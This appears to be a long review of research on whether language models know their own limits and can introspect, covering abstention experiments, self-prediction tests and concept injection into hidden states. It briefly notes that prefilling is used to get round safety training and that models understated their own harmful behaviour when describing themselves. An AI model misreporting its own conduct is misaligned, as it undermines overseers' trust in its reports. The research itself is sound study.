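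The failure rate makes the scaffolding look better than it is. It counts only errors in weak subjects, where the program is meant to stop the model from answering. A program that caught every question in those subjects would bring the rate to zero even if whoever received the questions got them all wrong. The accuracy column is a fairer test, and it still shows a gain of about 10 points on the parts the program did not hand over. But the model would not have failed 39 percent of the parts that were handed over. When Wang assumed that the recipient was right half the time, as in a separate set of 540 cases, the share of parts solved rose from 37 to 47 percent. Failed requests to the models also left 28 percent of the data missing, and counting the missing answers as wrong reduces the 76 percent fall to about 55 percent.

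The instruction to act on the scores also helped significantly, despite the abstract's claim that only outside constraint works. The table suggests that it didn't help more because models were not choosing the right parts to hand over. With the instruction, they handed over more than twice as many parts as before, but their accuracy on the parts they kept barely rose.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the models knew their limits. Wang's main measure of self-knowledge is the gap between a model's accuracy when it also has to place a bet and its accuracy when it answers freely, which doesn't use the size of the bets. He calls this gap "universally positive" and reads it as overconfidence, but he takes the absolute difference, which can't be negative. A better indication of self-knowledge is whether a model's bets, refusals, requests for tools and other signs of doubt point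 to the same questions. Across the eight models with enough data, the average correlation between these signs ranged from −0.06 to 0.36, so some of the models may have had little self-knowledge to act on.

### Poor information or poor use of it

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems more cleanly, because its outside rule relies only on what the model itself reports. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses the number of points stated in the prompt. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91 percent confident. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered almost every question at every penalty from 0.1 to 100. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

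The researchers then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The improvement shows that the models had failed to act on their own stated doubts. However, both still scored below 0, which a model would get by always abstaining. The scaffolding corrected how the models used their confidence, and the remaining loss came from inaccuracy in the confidence itself. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence averaged 89 percent, with an ECE of 50 percent.

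*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) attributes models' poor decisions almost entirely to inaccurate estimates of their own chance of success. Each model received a series of offers for nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete about half. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model estimated its chance of success. Every model was overconfident, but its decisions were roughly rational given its estimates. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned more as their failures accumulated, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete.

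The stakes may explain much of the disagreement between these two studies. With equal gains and losses, accepting is sensible at any confidence above 50 percent, so a model that goes ahead whenever it thinks success is likely will look rational in the contract experiment and reckless when a wrong answer loses 10 points. The wording of the instructions also matters. Gemma 3 27B rarely abstained under the instructions that Kumaran and colleagues had written for GPT-4o, even when told to answer only if it was more than 70 percent confident. With one paraphrase of the same instructions, it abstained on every question at the highest threshold.

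Newer models respond strongly to doubt when it appears in their own reasoning. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) interrupted models just before they finished thinking and inserted a first-person sentence expressing either confidence or doubt about the answer. The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool. Across nine open-weight models, models called tools more often after doubt than after confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

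The sentence expressing doubt did not help the smaller models choose the right questions. When it changed what they did, the new choice suited their ability only 42 percent of the time, 2 points more than if the changes had fallen on questions at random. A model that knew its limits would have ignored the doubt on questions it could answer. The researchers inserted both sentences regardless of the question, so the result doesn't show how closely a model's own doubts would match the questions it can't answer.

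A single sentence of doubt was enough to change what these models did, which weakens the case for choosing scaffolding over self-knowledge. Training that made doubt arise on the right questions could improve their decisions without an outside program. Such training would also help scaffolding. The program in MIRROR had information only about which subjects a model was bad at, and it would need a reliable signal about each question to avoid handing over ones the model could have answered.

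## Predicting one's own behaviour better than an outsider can

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered. A different model might guess that answer just as well, in which case the first model would not need privileged access to succeed. A language model has privileged access if it has information about its own states that an outsider could not recover from the input or from the model's past behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger: you know whether you are hungry without having to watch your own behaviour, as other people would.

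### The cross-prediction test

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025; first published as a preprint in October 2024) tested this idea experimentally in *Looking Inward*. A model sees a prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and has to predict the second letter of the answer it would give. If it answers "Togo" when simply asked to continue the list, the right prediction is "o". In other tasks, it predicts whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model has to reply without written reasoning, because otherwise it could write out "Togo" and copy the letter.

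The test has three steps:

1. The researchers record a model's answers and fine-tune the model on 30,000 examples of correct predictions about them. The result is M1.
2. They fine-tune a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of predictions about M1. Because the first round of training slightly changes how M1 behaves, M2 learns from M1's new answers.
3. They ask both models to predict M1's answers on six datasets that neither saw in training.

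If both models rely only on their training examples, M1 should have no consistent advantage. If M1 predicts its own behaviour better than M2 does, it seems to have information that M2 could not learn from M1's behaviour.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
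| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

General ability cannot explain these results, since GPT-4o is more capable than Llama but predicted Llama's answers worse than Llama did. More data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 points. Even the best models were wrong about half the time, and before the training they did little or no better than always giving the most common answer to each kind of question.

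Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of M1, the trained GPT-4o, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about hypothetical answers. On prompts where this changed the model's answer, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour would have kept predicting the old answers.

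The ability did not extend to harder tasks. The models could not reliably predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or detect that a user's opinion had biased their answers. The training also did not consistently improve performance on most of Laine and colleagues' situational awareness tests, or on tasks where copies of a model had to coordinate.

### Simulation without monitoring

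Binder and colleagues suspect that M1 simulates itself, computing "Togo" internally as it would when answering the prompt, and then works out the second letter. This would explain the failure with stories, because a model would have to simulate many words before reaching the character's name. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but point out that it need not involve second-order computation. M1 could find the second letter of "Togo" without representing "Togo" as its own answer, just as it could find the second letter of the capital of France.

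*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection only if it gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that needs no more computation. This is stricter than the "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025), which requires only that a report of an internal state be accurate and that the state help to cause it. Song and colleagues object that a person who reads their temperature off a thermometer would meet the lightweight definition.

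In Comşa and Shanahan's example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with two GPT and two Gemini models, but varied the instructions. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judging their own temperature did no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

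Temperature is an unfavourable test case, though. It affects how the software picks a word after the model has computed the probabilities, so the model's hidden states contain no direct trace of it. A model could fail this test and still have privileged access to things it does compute, such as the answer it is about to give.

Song and colleagues cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models. But self-simulation seems to fail their standard for privileged access, because a third party who can run M1 could give it the original prompt and read the second letter of its answer. That would take no more computation than asking M1 for a prediction and would be far more reliable. M1 has an advantage only over an outsider who can study its past answers but can't run it. That advantage is still evidence that M1 uses more than its training examples, but it gives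 developers little reason to ask M1 to predict an answer they could easily obtain.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

M1 may also predict its own behaviour better than M2 does because the two models differ. Song, Hu and Mahowald argued for this explanation in a separate 2025 study, which compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the study covered 21 models and that the researchers attributed the agreement they found to general similarity between the models. Binder's experiment can't exclude this explanation because none of the outsiders was a near-copy of M1.

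*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did test near-copies of the model being described. The researchers trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are patterns in its hidden states that respond to particular kinds of input, such as city names. Each model received a pattern and had to say what it responds to. A judge gave Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features an average score of 76 out of 100, and those of the unrelated Qwen3-8B 70. But the earlier Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions both scored 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, which rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the smaller model's hidden states into those of the larger one.

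These results suggest that the advantage comes from the predicting and predicted models sharing internal representations, as closely related models also do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the self-prediction studies similarly. It accepts that models predict themselves better than others do, but attributes this to each model's access to its learned abstractions rather than to explicit awareness of its own processing.

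The largest positive study since Binder's, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), leaves the same question open. It had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each model would say about a slightly different patient, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the prediction errors.

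The researchers also swapped in explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. These helped less, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the share of errors eliminated fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. In every family, an outsider's explanation provided nearly nine-tenths or more of the benefit. The remaining advantage may reflect self-knowledge, but similarity between models in the same family would also produce it, since all the outside explanations came from other families.

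### Reporting trained-in preferences

Predicting an answer doesn't require knowing what led to it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how they weigh the considerations behind a decision. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training data.

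To find out which weights the models had learned, the researchers had them make new choices and fitted a statistical model to those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports had almost no correlation with these weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what buyers want cannot explain the result.

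The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also raised the correlation for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

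Common sense is a more serious alternative explanation for the results with the new characters. The models had no trained-in preferences for these characters, so they presumably chose what they expected most people to want, and any model could guess the weights behind such choices. The extra training may only have taught them to express these guesses on the right scale.

The trained-in weights raise a different problem, because learning to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught the models that Macbeth likes high ceilings. They could then recite this stored fact without monitoring the decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

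The study also does not test for privileged access, because it has no M2. An outsider could estimate Macbeth's weights from his choices, much as the researchers did. The researchers could add a comparison using data they already have, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were trained on the same choices. If GPT-4o-mini's reports matched GPT-4o's learned weights as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, GPT-4o's reports would not depend on anything private to it.

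### Predicting one's own success

Later studies applied Binder's comparison to predicting whether a model will answer correctly. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6 percent accurate and Qwen's 78.2 percent. Llama answers about 78 percent of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been just as accurate, which makes the tie less informative.

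Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Across all questions, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right and wrong on mostly the same questions, so a signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the others'. When only one of the two models was right, the model's own states gave an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none on mathematics.

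This suggests that a model has some private information about whether it can recall a fact. The size of the advantage is hard to interpret, because on these questions any signal of the other model's success leads to the wrong prediction. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model can report it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no self-prediction advantage for natural behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change how a model responds, such as whether renaming two parameters would stop the model from misdescribing a piece of code. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Both models are small, and Binder's weakest model also had almost no advantage.

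### Predicting refusals, difficulty and general tendencies

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked 15 models to predict their own responses, without training them for it. The models predicted which words they would associate with a target word, whether they would answer or refuse a request, and which of four questions they would find hardest. The researchers put chance at 50 percent on every test. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, averaging 73 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50 percent despite being among the strongest models on ordinary benchmarks.

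The 50 percent baseline is doubtful for the association test, because most of the words offered did not appear in the models' lists, and a model that always predicted "no" would have scored above 50 percent. The best actual score was 63 percent, because the models predicted far too many matches. On refusals, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32 percent. Nearly all the models mainly erred by predicting that they would refuse requests they then answered, though each model judged for itself whether it had answered. On difficulty, larger models scored about 70 percent and smaller ones about 60, but models that reason at length did no better than comparable models that don't. The benchmark also doesn't test how well a second model could predict the same behaviour, so a high score could come from knowing what chatbots usually refuse or find hard.

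*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with their predictions about AI agents in general. It measured nine kinds of behaviour in 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One was how often a model abandons a right answer when a user objects, measured separately for each school or university subject. The models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own rates. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the real rates. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28.

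The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35, though averaging also removes some of the noise in individual predictions. In a fairer comparison, which took each model's predictions separately, the correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was that it understated harmful behaviour more than when it answered the same question about AI agents in general.

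Blandfort and Pawar suggest that their results differ from Binder's because the same computation can produce both an answer and a prediction of its second letter. How often a model gives in to users, by contrast, is a pattern across hundreds of conversations, so no single computation contains it. Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

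## Detecting a planted internal state

Researchers can check a model's prediction of its own behaviour by watching what it does, but they cannot check a report such as "I was thinking about bread" in the same way. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey therefore used concept injection to plant a known state in the model. Other groups have since repeated the main experiment on open-weight models, and they disagree about what it measures.

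### How concept injection works

A language model breaks text into tokens and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. Researchers also call these numbers activations. A concept vector is another list of the same length, so a researcher can add it to a hidden state number by number. Lindsey's test has five steps:

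1. Derive a vector for the concept. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its hidden state just before it replied. He then subtracted the average hidden state for the same request about other words. What remains is roughly the part specific to bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials.
3. Add the vector at one layer while the model reads the question and writes its reply.
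4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. Run the same conversation without adding anything. If the model claims to detect a thought on one of these control trials, that is a false alarm.

The third step changes the hidden state *h* at the chosen layer into

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *v* is the concept vector and *α* is the strength of the injection. If the strength is too high, the model's replies become incoherent.

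A model with an injected concept tends to mention that concept whether or not it detects the injection, and it could then infer the injection from its own words. Lindsey therefore counted a reply as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

### What Lindsey found in Claude

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 percent of trials with no false alarms in 100 control trials. The 20 percent comes from the best combination of strength and layer, with the layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, so it somewhat overstates how well the models did across settings. But choosing the best setting can't explain how the models named the right concept at all.

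Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the vectors might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. He injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the models did not say "yes" more often. The second was that a model might claim to detect a thought because this was the easiest way to start talking about the injected concept, such as bread. He told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread without claiming to detect a thought. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18 percent of 50 trials.

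Detection depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspection.

Another experiment used prefilling, in which a user writes part of the model's reply for it. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" as its answer. He then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector into the hidden states before the prefilled word, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect.

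Claude therefore seems to check a word against what it was computing beforehand. This need not involve a general ability to inspect its thoughts. A model already predicts each next word, and Lindsey suggests that a small circuit could compare that stored prediction with the word that appears. Such a circuit would help a model notice prefills, which people use to get round safety training. Injection had the strongest effect just over halfway through the network and was ineffective at the layer that worked best for detecting injected concepts, so checking words and detecting injections probably rely on different mechanisms.

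Lindsey's last experiment tested whether models can control their internal states. He told models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and compared their hidden states with the vector for that word. Telling them not to think about the word produced a weaker match, though still a slightly closer one than for other words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. All the models he tested did this, including weak ones. But the experiment doesn't require a model to monitor its state and adjust it, and Lindsey notes that the effect may not involve introspection.

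Lindsey is also cautious about the other results, calling the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent" in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Claude sometimes added that an injected thought felt "overly intense" or stirred an emotion, but the experiment gives no reason to believe these details. Lindsey used only a few prompts, and models never encounter injections in training, so the results may not reveal much about how models report their ordinary states.

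Lindsey also concedes that he did not directly show that Claude represents its own state as such, but he offers an indirect argument. A tendency to say "bread" could produce the reply "I am thinking about bread" without any self-monitoring, because the model might begin with "I am thinking about" and then add "bread". That tendency alone cannot produce "Yes, I detect an injected thought", because something must first register that the tendency is out of place. Lindsey suggests that this could be as simple as a mechanism that responds when hidden states differ from those expected in the context.

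### Signals that do not reach the answer

Lindsey's vector stayed on while Claude wrote its reply, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude's hidden states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a freely available model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and a stricter procedure. They injected a concept only while the model processed a first exchange with fixed wording, then switched the injection off and asked the model whether it had detected it. The only trace left was in the intermediate results that the model stores for each token it reads and reuses when processing later tokens. The researchers measured the probability that the model would answer "yes" rather than collecting replies.

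When they asked the question without further explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. They then added a document that explained how earlier hidden states can influence later processing and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" rose to 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

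Results from the other prompts make it less likely that the model learned from the document where to look. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four ways of describing the intervention with six choices of background text, and scored each combination by its average accuracy on injected and uninjected trials, so chance is 50 percent. The true description with the explanatory document scored 70 percent. A false description, in which the researchers had fine-tuned the model, scored 84 percent with the same document. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" also scored 84 percent with meaningless filler as the background text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent.

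The right prompt may instead remove an obstacle to saying "yes". The researchers looked for this obstacle with the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into the word probabilities the network would produce if it ended there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62 of the 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. A researcher who read only the model's replies could have concluded that the model detected nothing.

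The injection also shifted answers to factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, though it hardly changed answers to easy ones. Under several prompts, the answers to these harder questions shifted more than the answer about injection did. Some of the effect on that answer may therefore come from injections disturbing whatever answers the model is unsure of.

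The researchers also tested whether the model could tell which concept they had injected, by giving it a shuffled list of nine concepts and asking for the number of the injected one. Under the best prompt, its late layers identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but never "cats" or "bread". Overall, they carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. However, detection was at chance under the prompts that gave the most information about the concept. A planted concept can evidently persist in a model and influence a forced choice without the model reporting that anything happened. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the model can report an intervention.

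### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran Lindsey's test on two much larger open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a thought in up to 53.9 percent of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 31.7 and 12.9 percent. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50, so the true false-alarm rates could still be several percent.

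If the models could partly identify what was in their hidden states, their wrong guesses should have been close in meaning to the right answer, as "cake" is to "bread". But 75 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses also tended towards concrete, pleasant things. The models seem to have detected something unusual and then named whatever came most easily.

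Three further results suggest that detecting a thought and naming it depend on different processes:

- Before the question, the model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the injected concept, such as "Bread". The hint improved naming more than detection at every layer. At one layer, it raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 percent.
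- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it detected thoughts about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been at a middle or late layer.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its replies, while its right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

The model may therefore name the concept correctly mostly because the vector keeps steering it until it says "bread". Naming the right concept was half of Lindsey's test, and that half may show only that injections work. He made a similar point, writing that the interesting question is how a model notices an injection, since any steered model will tend to talk about the concept.

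The raw detection rates also overstate how well Qwen detects injections. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where these two rates differed clearly, it claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked about its own injection, so a general willingness to agree does not explain all of the detection.

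Other replications have had the same problem. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that "yes" answers in open models may reflect a distorted output rather than introspection. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) traced apparent detection in the small model Llama 3.1 8B to a general shift towards "yes". Yet the same model could identify which sentence had received the injection with up to 88 percent accuracy. A bias towards "yes" cannot help a model locate the injection, so this task is a better test of whether the injection left information that the model can use.

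### Introspection or a sense that something is odd

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection has to meet two conditions, privileged access and second-order computation. They compare second-order computation with reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

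They first apply the conditions to an earlier task from Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in which a model reads short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers measure how far the model's hidden state for each sentence lies along a chosen direction and label the sentence as high or low. The model then sees some labelled sentences in a new conversation and has to label others. Ji-An and colleagues interpreted success as evidence that models can monitor their own activations, since the labels were based on those activations.

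The labels might still be predictable from the sentences. In one version, Ji-An and colleagues found the direction by training a classifier to separate ethical from unethical actions, so a model could score well by judging whether the action was ethical. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The resulting direction was equally part of the model's hidden states, but it no longer matched an obvious feature of the text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to what it would have been if the model had always given the more common label.

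In the other version, the direction was the one along which the hidden states varied most. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each word before the network processes it, and the classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the language model did. Singh and colleagues found the same for a 2026 task by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models judge how strongly they hold a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicts it. A classifier given only the embeddings of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57 percent on one set of labels for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 48 percent for the model itself.

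These classifiers show that the tasks can't be used to determine whether the language models relied on the input, though they don't prove that the models did. The results with shuffled labels are weaker evidence against introspection, because a model might have access to states that matter for its work and still be unable to report an arbitrary combination of thousands of numbers, much as people can report a mood but not the activity of a random set of neurons.

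Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because nothing in the text reveals whether the researcher has added a vector. The second condition is harder to meet. In Lindsey's test, "something altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only that its state was unusual would get the same score. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims with what they call a gaslight trial, in which they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, but do not alter its hidden states.

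| Trial | Vector added to the hidden states | State likely to be unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes |
| Gaslight | No | Yes |

They tested five open-weight models and report that four often mistook gaslight trials for injections. The most informative results come from Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, which could do Lindsey's original task. When the only choices were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama and Qwen labelled gaslight trials as injected thoughts. This could be a reasonable answer, since the prompt had, in the everyday sense, put a thought into the model. But all three models failed when they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still mostly chose injection, and Qwen favoured "no intervention".

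The result undermines the claim that these models recognise interventions on their hidden states. It is weaker evidence about whether they monitor themselves, because the gaslight text was in the prompt. A model could have identified those trials by reading the prompt, without introspection, so its failure may reflect a poor grasp of the task. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that a system could monitor what its states contain without knowing where they came from. The wording matters too. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured 79 to 94 percent accuracy for the same model once they added any background document.

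Passing the three-way test would not satisfy Singh and colleagues either. They imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden state exceeds a certain size. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without representing the model's state, just as a smoke alarm detects a fire without representing it. The actual mechanism is probably more selective. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected random noise of the same size as the concept vector, it hardly changed the model's answers. Lindsey's random vectors had to be about four times as strong as his concept vectors before Opus 4.1 detected them, and even then it did so on only 9 of 100 trials. The mechanism seems to respond to directions that have meaning in the model, but it could do so without representing the model's state.

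### What happens inside the network

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026), as summarised by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, traced the mechanism behind Gemma 3 27B's "yes" and "no" answers. It found a set of late features (patterns in the network's activity) that act as a gate and produce "no" by default. Earlier features, called evidence carriers, respond to an injection and suppress the gate, allowing the model to say "yes".

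If models answer "no" by default, that would explain why false alarms are so rare, and why Qwen's signal could be strong in its late layers but missing from its answer. It would also fit what Macar and colleagues found about training. The ability was absent in base models and appeared after the further training that turns them into assistants, which also teaches them to refuse some requests. When the researchers removed the directions associated with refusal from the hidden states, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Some models may therefore score badly because they have learned to deny having thoughts.

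Singh and colleagues cite this work as a first step towards the evidence they want. So far it describes how an anomaly signal reaches the answer, but it does not establish that the signal represents the anomaly as a fact about the model's own state. Evidence carriers might respond just as strongly to a strange prompt.

### A year of replications

Results from open models are inconsistent so far. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success on one of the two models that Lederman and Mahowald used. The difference may come from the scoring, since the replication applied Lindsey's strict criterion, while Lederman and Mahowald's grader was very lenient about whether a guess was correct. The post suggests that something about Claude, perhaps the assistant character that Anthropic trains it to play, makes introspection possible in a way that Llama's character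 does not.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), which appeared on 4 December, is the broadest comparison so far. Derek Shiller, of the AI welfare organisation Eleos AI, repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined how correct answers relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states, and tested how much of the evidence other explanations could account for. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these explanations account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

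This conclusion depends partly on Shiller's assumption that nobody should expect current training methods to produce introspection, which means that an adequate simpler explanation counts against introspection. Someone who thought introspection would help a model predict text or spot prefills might remain undecided given the same results. Shiller also says that definitive conclusions are not possible, because only developers can inspect the most promising models. In his view, those developers now have to show that their models differ from the open ones.

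### States that nobody planted

Anthropic has since studied states that arise without injection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens measures how a pattern in the hidden states affects what the model later says, averaged over many contexts. The researchers call the patterns it finds the J-space.

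They argue that the J-space resembles the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. On this theory, a small part of what the brain processes is available for report, deliberate reasoning and other flexible uses, while the rest runs automatically. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their commentary is well informed but not entirely independent, because they discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress and their questions helped shape it.

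The lens's main advantage for measuring self-monitoring is that it might let researchers check a model's reports about its ordinary states, without adding anything to the network. If a model says it was considering Paris while working out a problem, a researcher could use the lens to see whether "Paris" was among the concepts ready for report. The lens could also refine the injection test. If models detected planted patterns inside the J-space but missed equally strong ones outside it, that would show which of their states they can report on.

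The study does not solve the problem of second-order computation. The lens selects patterns by their effect on what a model says, so the model should be expected to be able to say them. The more substantial claim is that the model also uses the same patterns for reasoning and other purposes. Even so, a model with "bread" in its J-space may be ready to talk about bread without representing that it is thinking about bread. Lindsey had already pointed out this gap in his own experiment.

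### What would count as evidence

Lederman and Mahowald write that open models "seem able to introspect", while Singh and colleagues find no adequate evidence of metacognitive monitoring, but both groups think models can detect that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald are willing to call this introspection even when the model then makes up what it noticed, and compare it with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Singh and colleagues use the word more strictly, but add that the researchers they criticise define introspection more modestly and do not claim a dedicated capacity to inspect hidden states.

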